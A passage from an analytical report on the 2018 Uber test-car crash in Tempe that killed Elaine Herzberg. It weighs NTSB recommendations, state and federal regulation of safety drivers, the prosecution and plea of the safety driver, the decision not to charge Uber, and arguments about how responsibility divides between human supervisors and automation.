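| H-19-48 | NHTSA | Evaluate those reports, including how companies monitor safety drivers | Open, unacceptable response |
| H-19-49 | Arizona | Require an application with a plan for crashes and inattentive operators | Open, awaiting response |
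| H-19-50 | Arizona | Have experts review each application before granting a permit | Open, awaiting response |
| H-19-51 | American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators | Tell the states about the crash and urge them to adopt both Arizona measures | Closed December 2020 |
| H-19-52 | Uber ATG | Finish its safety management system | Closed April 2024 |

The open statuses are as of April 2026. The closing dates come from the NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*, which does not state whether the board was satisfied in either case, so closure doesn't prove that the recipient did what the board asked. By 2024 Uber ATG no longer existed as a separate business because Aurora, another self-driving developer, had bought it.

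### The federal refusal

A safety self-assessment is a developer's own description of how it keeps its testing safe. NHTSA's guidance listed 12 topics for these reports, but companies did not have to write one, and the agency did not evaluate those it received. By late 2019, 16 companies had submitted one. Uber ATG submitted its report in November 2018, nearly eight months after Herzberg's death.

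Ensar Becic, an NTSB investigator, said that some of the reports had a good amount of detail while others "frankly, read like marketing brochures", according to The Truth About Cars' *Regulators, Mount Up* (2019). For safety drivers, the federal guidance only encouraged companies to consider whether it was reasonable and appropriate to monitor the driver's engagement.

NHTSA (2020) rejected both recommendations in a letter of 6 March. Its acting administrator, James Owens, wrote that he knew of no consensus among developers on how to judge the safety information in such reports. He called the voluntary approach "the best and quickest way" to achieve transparency and safety, and promised to reconsider when understanding had improved. He asked the NTSB to record the response as acceptable, but more than six years later the board still lists it as unacceptable.

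The lack of consensus is a reasonable objection to H-19-48, which asked the agency to evaluate the reports, but a poor one to H-19-47, which asked only that companies submit them. The agency might have replied that compulsory reports would just be more promotional material if nobody evaluated them, but it did not make that argument in its letter.

The objection is also weaker for safety drivers than for software. The NTSB agreed that there was no standard test of how well an automated driving system perceives the road, but the human side of a test programme is much simpler to check. A reviewer can ask how many people sit in each car, how long they drive, whether a camera sounds an alarm when they look away, and how often a supervisor watches the video. In March 2018, Uber ATG had one person in each car driving for up to ten hours, with no such alarm, and supervisors rarely watched the video.

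### Arizona's response

Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing on 26 March 2018, eight days after the crash. That October he created the Institute of Automated Mobility to do research and advise on policy. But the state did not change its rules for test cars with a person inside, and the NTSB noted in November 2019 that other developers could still test there as Uber had.

The board's letter to the governor asked for a reply within 90 days. In April 2026, both recommendations were still listed as "awaiting response." The state had acted quickly against one company but left in place the arrangement that had allowed that company to test without showing anyone a plan for inattentive drivers.

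As of June 2019, 21 states had no regulations on testing automated driving systems. Arizona was among the 29 that had some, so having regulations may mean little.

### Rules and guidance for safety drivers

Pennsylvania, where Uber ATG had its headquarters, also had no guidance when Uber was testing in Pittsburgh before the crash. Its transport department published guidance in July 2018, and officials told the NTSB that Uber's conduct in Tempe had significantly influenced it. Applicants had to describe how they trained operators and dealt with fatigue and inattention. To test above 25 mph, a company needed either a second person in the front seat or enhanced training for a driver working alone.

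The scheme was voluntary, but all six developers testing in the state applied. The department asked each for more documents or clarification before approving its application, and in late 2019 all of them had two people in each car. This suggests that the review had some effect, although companies had their own reasons to be careful after Tempe. A 2022 state law, Act 130, required a certificate from the department and made it possible to run cars with nobody inside.

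California's rules for testing automated vehicles date from 2014, and the state expanded them in April 2018 to cover driverless tests. As the NTSB described them in 2019, a company had to obtain a permit, train its test drivers, and first try out its system in controlled conditions. The driver had to be either physically controlling the car or actively monitoring it. The rules did not require a second person in the car.

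Engineering bodies have also written voluntary guidance. SAE International first issued J3018 in March 2015, three years before the crash, and has since revised it. The document covers how to train and oversee operators of prototype cars, choose routes and move gradually to harder ones. In November 2019 the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group that works with SAE, published a best practice on selecting, training and overseeing safety drivers.

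Applied to Uber's operation in Tempe in March 2018, these measures would have made very different demands.

| Measure | Likely effect on Uber's set-up in Tempe |
|---|---|
| Arizona's executive orders | None |
| California's permit rules | Application, crash reports and annual disengagement figures; a driver could still work alone |
| Pennsylvania's 2018 guidance | A second person or enhanced training at 45 mph, and a plan for inattention |
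| SAE J3018 (2015) | Better oversight of drivers, if Uber had chosen to follow it |
| H-19-49 and H-19-50 | A plan for inattentive drivers that outside experts had to review first |

California's rules would have had the least effect on what happened inside the car. Uber's procedures already required Vasquez to monitor the road, and a state rule repeating that duty would not have given anyone a reason to check her video. Disengagement figures might have drawn attention to how often Uber's cars needed help, but they would not have revealed a driver looking at a phone.

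Pennsylvania's condition comes closest to addressing the crash, because Uber's cars in Tempe went up to 45 mph. But companies could meet it either by adding a second employee, which would have put a colleague beside Vasquez, or by giving drivers enhanced training, which was cheaper. Uber could have chosen the training, and might have argued that the extra training it already gave drivers before moving them to solo work was enough.

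The two Arizona recommendations would have required Uber to write a plan for dealing with inattentive drivers and defend it to outside reviewers before testing. Reviewers who knew the research could have asked why Uber was removing the second operator and how often managers checked the cameras. But they might have accepted a weak plan, because the recommendations set no minimum number of operators or standard of supervision.

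The NTSB has since made a more specific request for consumer cars. In 2026, it asked NHTSA in recommendation H-26-4 to require new partially automated cars to have driver monitoring that warns about short glances adding up over time and distinguishes looking at the road from looking at a phone held in front of it. Such a system might have caught Vasquez's many short looks down, but the recommendation would not have applied to her car because it covers partially automated passenger cars.

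## How investigators, prosecutors and scholars divided responsibility

The NTSB had to determine which of many failures caused the Tempe crash, and it addressed recommendations to regulators and companies to help prevent another. Prosecutors had to decide whether anyone had committed a crime, and they reached their decision about Uber before the NTSB published its conclusions.

### The NTSB's probable cause

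The board's statement of probable cause puts the failures in three tiers:

- The probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the automated driving system (ADS), "because she was visually distracted throughout the trip by her personal cell phone".
- Three failings at Uber ATG contributed: inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks, ineffective oversight of its operators, and a lack of adequate ways to deal with their automation complacency. The board traced all three to an inadequate safety culture.
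- Two further factors were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired, and the Arizona Department of Transportation's insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing.

Herzberg had methamphetamine in her blood. The statement calls her "impaired", but the board wrote in its findings that drug use had "possibly" affected her perception and judgement.

The statement does not mention the road, including the misleading brick path on the median. Herzberg's daughter told Wired that she and her mother had often crossed there, sometimes to charge their phones at an outlet in the median. The city has since filled in the paths and put up more signs. Streetsblog's *Human driver of driverless car charged in 2018 ped death* (2020) noted that an SUV travelling at a legal 40 mph is very likely to kill a pedestrian.

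The NTSB uses "probable cause" to mean its conclusion about what most likely caused an accident, not the evidence a prosecutor needs to charge someone. Under the agency's regulations, its investigations have "no formal issues and no adverse parties" and do not determine anyone's rights or liabilities. Uber ATG was a formal party to the investigation and Vasquez was not, although the board listed her failure first in its probable cause.

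Vasquez's lawyers, Kratter and Morrison, rightly warned the court against confusing the two meanings, but they were less careful with the board's findings. They claimed that her conduct "barely cracked" the board's top ten concerns because it appears ninth and tenth in a numbered list of 19. The list doesn't rank concerns, since its second item is that the emergency services responded in good time. They also wrote that the board had blamed her inattention directly on Uber's negligence. The board found that Uber's safety culture had "created conditions" that contributed to her distraction, but it made no finding of negligence.

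Green, the human factors writer, objects to the statement for a different reason. On Visual Expert he argues that the NTSB's conclusion contradicts its own analysis, which emphasised that people perform much worse when supervising a car than when driving one. The conclusion and the analysis can be reconciled, because a lapse can be typical of people in a job and still be what allowed a particular crash. But the board made a judgement in choosing the failure closest to the collision. It could reasonably have named the whole arrangement, in which one unmonitored person supervised an unfinished system, as the probable cause.

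### Landsberg's statement

Bruce Landsberg, the board's vice chairman, agreed with the report and added his own statement six days after the board adopted it. He refused to call the crash an accident because he thought it foreseeable, "except for the exact time and place". He pointed out that nearly three-quarters of pedestrian deaths happen in the dark and more than 70 percent happen between intersections.

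Landsberg attributed Vasquez's 23 looks at a phone in three minutes to automation complacency, which he thought had developed because Vasquez had made the same trip successfully 73 times. In his view, Uber's managers had also become complacent, and had removed the second operator partly because "everything was going so well".

The idea that managers can make the same error as drivers is useful, but it fits Uber's record poorly. Company documents reportedly showed the cars struggling to go 13 miles without help. Employees told Wired that leaders wanted operators to "crush miles", and by late 2017 Uber claimed to be driving 84,000 miles a week. Managers under that pressure may have knowingly accepted a risk. Uber denies that cost played any part in the decision.

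Landsberg also held Herzberg partly responsible, while acknowledging that some would call this victim-blaming. He told NHTSA to create "appropriate safety regulation" for automated vehicles.

### The decision not to charge Uber

Tempe police were looking at the driver's conduct within a day of the crash. According to Wired, a search warrant for her phones listed vehicular manslaughter as the offence under investigation. Three days after the crash, Uber representatives told police and federal investigators that the ADS had recognised Herzberg but had done nothing to avoid her, and that avoiding her was Vasquez's job.

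Vasquez's lawyers argue that police let Uber steer the investigation. Investigators did depend on Uber to interpret its software. The case against Vasquez depended much less on Uber, because police had the camera's memory card before dawn and got the streaming record from Hulu. Uber's influence probably mattered more for what police learned about the company itself. A technical programme manager at Uber phoned the lead detective to warn that Vasquez might take too much of the blame. He described the company as "very clever about liability as opposed to being smart about responsibility". The defence says prosecutors never told the grand jury about the call.

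The Maricopa County Attorney's Office, which covers Tempe, had worked with Uber on a public safety campaign. It referred the case to neighbouring Yavapai County to avoid a conflict of interest, as the law firm Jones Day (2019) explains. On 4 March 2019, Yavapai County Attorney Polk (2019) wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". Her letter gives no reasons. Her decision on Uber removed the conflict, so she returned the case to Maricopa County for further review.

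Motor Authority, citing Fox 10, later reported that prosecutors "didn't file more serious criminal charges" because the NTSB had found Vasquez's failure to be the main cause. That finding cannot explain why Uber was not charged in 2019, because prosecutors made that decision before the NTSB determined the cause.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 March 2018 | Uber settles with Herzberg's husband and daughter |
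| 4 March 2019 | Polk finds no basis for charging Uber |
| 19 November 2019 | NTSB adopts its report and probable cause |
| August 2020 | Grand jury indicts Vasquez |
| 28 July 2023 | Vasquez pleads guilty and receives three years' probation |

Polk made her decision eight and a half months before the board adopted its finding. If the claim is about Vasquez, it makes little sense, since a finding that she was the main cause gives little reason to charge her with a lesser offense. Someone may have made the mistake while condensing the Associated Press report, which mentions the decision on Uber and the NTSB's finding in consecutive sentences without connecting them. The finding could have discouraged Maricopa prosecutors from looking at Uber again after 2019, but there is no evidence that it did.

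Companies seldom face criminal charges over a death. In Stanford CIS's *Uber death leaves questions about self-driving car liability unanswered*, Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated vehicles, says a company's conduct would have to be egregious and reckless, such as paying bonuses to the test drivers who have the most close calls with pedestrians or misleading the government with false information about its cars. The NTSB found no such conduct at Uber.

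Stamp (2024), in *The Reckless Tolerance of Unsafe Autonomous Vehicle Testing*, argues that prosecutors should have charged Uber with negligent homicide. She points out that lawmakers and courts in Arizona and other states have consistently supported criminal sanctions for companies guilty of that offence. This shows that a company can commit the crime, but not that a jury would have convicted Uber.

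A prosecutor's best evidence against Uber would probably have been that by February 2018 its managers had caught 18 safety drivers breaking the phone policy, yet the company kept sending drivers out alone and rarely checked the video. Uber could have replied that it had trained its drivers, banned phones and fired nine people. Polk never explained her decision, so the public doesn't know how she weighed this evidence.

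### The charge against Vasquez

In August 2020 a Maricopa County grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide. She pleaded not guilty (Brasuell, 2020, *Back-Up Driver of Autonomous Vehicle Charged With Negligent Homicide of Pedestrian*). The offence carried a minimum of one year in prison (KTNV, *Backup driver in self driving Uber that killed woman pleads guilty*).

The charge depended on whether the safety driver's conduct was a gross deviation from the care a reasonable person would have taken in the same situation. Kratter and Morrison argued that prosecutors had let the grand jury compare her with someone driving an ordinary car, when it should have compared her with someone supervising an automated one.

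Supervising and driving are different tasks, but judging Vasquez as a supervisor might not have helped her much. The legal standard is what a reasonable supervisor would do, which isn't necessarily what most supervisors do. Prosecutors could have argued that a reasonable supervisor, trained and paid to watch the road, would take more care than an ordinary driver. The defence could have cited the research on complacency, but that research is more useful to a driver whose mind wandered than to one who looked towards a phone for a third of the drive.

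The defence also said the driver had been looking at work messages rather than a television show. If a jury had believed this, it would have seen her as following one of her employer's instructions at the expense of another, and "gross deviation" would have been much harder to prove.

### The plea and the sentence

On 28 July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment, which in Arizona means recklessly exposing someone to a substantial risk of imminent death or injury. Judge David Garbarino accepted the plea agreement and sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*, an Associated Press report carried by WSIU, describes the hearing. The prosecutor, Tiffany Brady, told the judge that Vasquez "had one job and one job only". Morrison asked for six months of unsupervised probation and said that, with a lone operator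 in the car, a crash was "not a question of if but when".

Vasquez pleaded guilty to an undesignated felony, which the court can later classify as a misdemeanour. Riess and Sottile reported for CNN that the judge would do this only "upon successful completion of her sentence". The third anniversary of the hearing was 28 July 2026. There appears to be no published report of whether she completed the probation or whether the court has reclassified the offence.

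Days after the plea, William Widen, a law professor, and Philip Koopman, the engineer whose work on road testing appears earlier, discussed the case in JURIST's *Level 3 Automated Vehicles and Criminal Law* (2023). They thought the prosecution was consistent with the few existing precedents, which hold the person at the controls responsible even while automation is driving. They compared it with the case of a Tesla owner in California who had recently pleaded no contest over deaths that occurred with Autopilot on. In both cases, they wrote, prosecutors had ignored complacency as an excuse, although complacency may have helped Vasquez avoid prison.

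### What the courts did not decide

Several academic accounts misstate the outcome of the case against Vasquez, and two describe a verdict that no court gave. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), a paper on moral responsibility in military teams that use AI, states that a judge found her solely liable and "entirely blameworthy", although she was still awaiting trial when the paper appeared. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) states that the courts found her "fully" at fault and that Uber was "completely exonerated". *Criminal Liability in AI-Enabled Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), published more than two years after her plea, describes her as still awaiting trial.

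In 2023 the judge accepted Vasquez's guilty plea to one offence. Morrison had told him that Uber should share some of the blame, but the judge did not have to rule on how to divide responsibility between Uber and Vasquez. No court cleared Uber either, because prosecutors decided not to charge it.

The civil courts didn't examine Uber's role either, because the company settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter ten days after the crash, for a sum the daughter put in the low millions, and later with her parents and son. Morgan, in *Autonomous driving, accidents and fatalities…where does responsibility lie?*, had pointed out that the lack of a prosecution would not free Uber from every form of legal liability. *What's my role?* (2024), a paper on modelling responsibility for safety-critical AI, calls the settlement a missed opportunity to test important questions of civil liability. It adds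 that Uber ATG preferred the word "resolved" to "settled" because the company had not admitted liability.

The defence suspects that Uber settled quickly to keep damaging documents out of a lawsuit. That is possible, but companies also settle quickly to limit bad publicity or because they expect to lose.

### She knew the rule

The argument against Vasquez is that she knew Uber banned phones, had trained for the hazard that Herzberg presented, and was paid to watch the road. Landsberg raised the phone ban in his statement, and Brady's remark about "one job" sums up the other two points.

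Some of her former colleagues agree. Flavio Beltran, who designed the poster at the Tempe site warning drivers not to use their phones, lost his job there for photographing a plane's vapour trail at work. When Wired asked whether her lapse was only a degree or two worse than his, he said no five times and added that hers was "like going above and beyond not doing your job".

Beltran's view carries some weight because he had done the same work and broken the same rule. But he and Adam Caplinger, a Pittsburgh operator whom Uber also fired, said company policy was partly to blame for their own lapses. Both told Wired they would not have taken a photograph with a second person in the car. As dismissed employees, they had a reason to put some of the blame on Uber, but they gave some of the only direct testimony on whether a colleague would have deterred phone use.

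Caplinger took his photograph at a red light on his first day alone and reported himself. Managers then showed him video of himself continuing to type while the car was moving, which he didn't remember doing. "My eyes did go to my phone a lot more than I realized," he said. His case suggests that drivers can start using a phone long before months of uneventful driving have made it feel safe, and can badly underestimate how often they do it.

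### Uber designed the job

Other writers put more of the responsibility on the company, because it knew or should have known how people behave when they supervise automation. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) argues that Vasquez may have been legally liable, but that it is far from clear Uber supported her well enough for her to be morally responsible for the crash. A company running a test fleet, unlike a safety driver, can reasonably be expected to know the psychology of complacency.

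*Bad, mad, and cooked* argues that Uber expected behaviour that was unrealistic for a reasonable person, and that the company could have learned this from more than 70 years of research. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* describes a class in which students were asked whether anyone can hover their hands and feet over the controls for hours, or react with 0.2 seconds' notice. They were also asked whether it was a design fault to let the driver bring a phone that plays video into the car.

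The car's alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, but Herzberg had been in view for at least 3.9 seconds, and Vasquez's job was to watch for her without waiting for an alert. The question about 0.2 seconds is therefore misleading. "Unrealistic" is also too strong for the experimental evidence, since 72 percent of supervising drivers avoided the obstacle in Volvo's test-track experiments. The job was hard to do reliably, so some failures were predictable, but most people could do it most of the time.

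A locked box for personal phones would have been cheap and would not have relied on the driver's willpower. But it would not have removed the work phone, which the defence said she was looking at.

Much of the disagreement is over whether Vasquez's failure was in staying alert or in putting her phone away. People often fail to stay alert for hours however hard they try, whereas leaving a phone in a bag takes one decision at the start of a shift. Research on complacency gives her a good excuse for losing attention but a weaker one for keeping the phone within reach, unless her employer required it.

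The driver's fault does not make Uber less responsible. An attentive driver would probably have prevented the death. A second operator or an attention alarm might well have prevented it too, even with a driver inclined to look at her phone, and only Uber could provide those.

### The moral crumple zone

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame when a complex automated system fails, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020) illustrates the idea with examples from aviation. As cockpits became more automated, blame for failures still fell on the pilots, the humans nearest the machine, while the automation received little scrutiny.

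The report applies the term to the Tempe safety driver, and parts of the case fit it well. Several people and organisations contributed to the crash, but prosecutors charged only the driver. Wired dates a similar shift in public attention to the summer of 2018, when police released the Hulu record and the press turned from Uber to Vasquez.

The term "moral crumple zone" fits her case less well in other respects. It works best for a person who had responsibility without real control, such as an operator whose instruments mislead them or whose commands the machine overrides. Vasquez had real control, because she had a clear view of the road and could take over at any moment. She wasn't looking for most of the last six seconds, and the machine didn't block any attempt to prevent the collision. Unlike a crumple zone, she could choose whether to do her job, and blaming her for looking away doesn't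 shift a machine's fault onto a bystander.

Someone who accepts this objection can still use Elish's idea in a narrower form. Vasquez may deserve blame for her own conduct, and her prosecution may still have protected Uber if it satisfied the demand for accountability. That is plausible for the criminal case, in which no court heard evidence against the company. It is much less true of the NTSB investigation, which devoted most of its findings to Uber, regulators and the design of the system. Uber also lost its permission to test in Arizona and closed its Tempe operation, eliminating nearly 300 jobs. Most of the employees who lost their jobs had no design role, and Wired found staff who were surprised that no leader had been fired over the death.

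### What the case implies for human oversight

*The State of AI Ethics Report* uses the Tempe crash to argue that having a human supervise an automated system gives little assurance of safety until someone has checked whether that person is able to intervene. Lawmakers and companies often treat such a supervisor as the safeguard in case the system fails.

Uber's arrangement would have passed many such checks on paper. The car had a trained human at the controls who knew its limits, could see the road and could override it instantly. A rule that required only a competent person with the power to intervene would not have prevented the crash. The rule would also have needed to make the company show how it knew that person was still paying attention.

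Widen and Koopman argue that a carmaker's description of its system does not settle who is criminally responsible. Uber said its robotaxi operated at Level 4, which needs no human help in a finished vehicle, but Vasquez still faced a charge because the company had made her responsible for intervening during testing. The two argue that a court could treat the owner of a Level 3 car the same way, even though the driver of such a car may read a book until the system signals them to take over.

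Some scholars want legislatures to decide when responsibility passes to the human. Europe permits one kind of Level 3 system under a standard that gives the driver ten seconds to take over after a request. At 45 mph, a car covers 660 feet in that time. Under such a rule, an alert 0.2 seconds before impact could not have made a driver responsible. The rule would not have covered Vasquez, though, because Uber required her to watch the road constantly rather than wait for an alert.

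Scholars also ask who should be held responsible for a crash if the human is not. If the law excuses the person in the driver's seat because the car never alerted them to take over, a prosecutor may have nobody to charge unless the manufacturer can be liable. Arizona left that question open in 2019, when Polk ruled out charges against Uber without explaining why, clearing the way to charge Vasquez alone.
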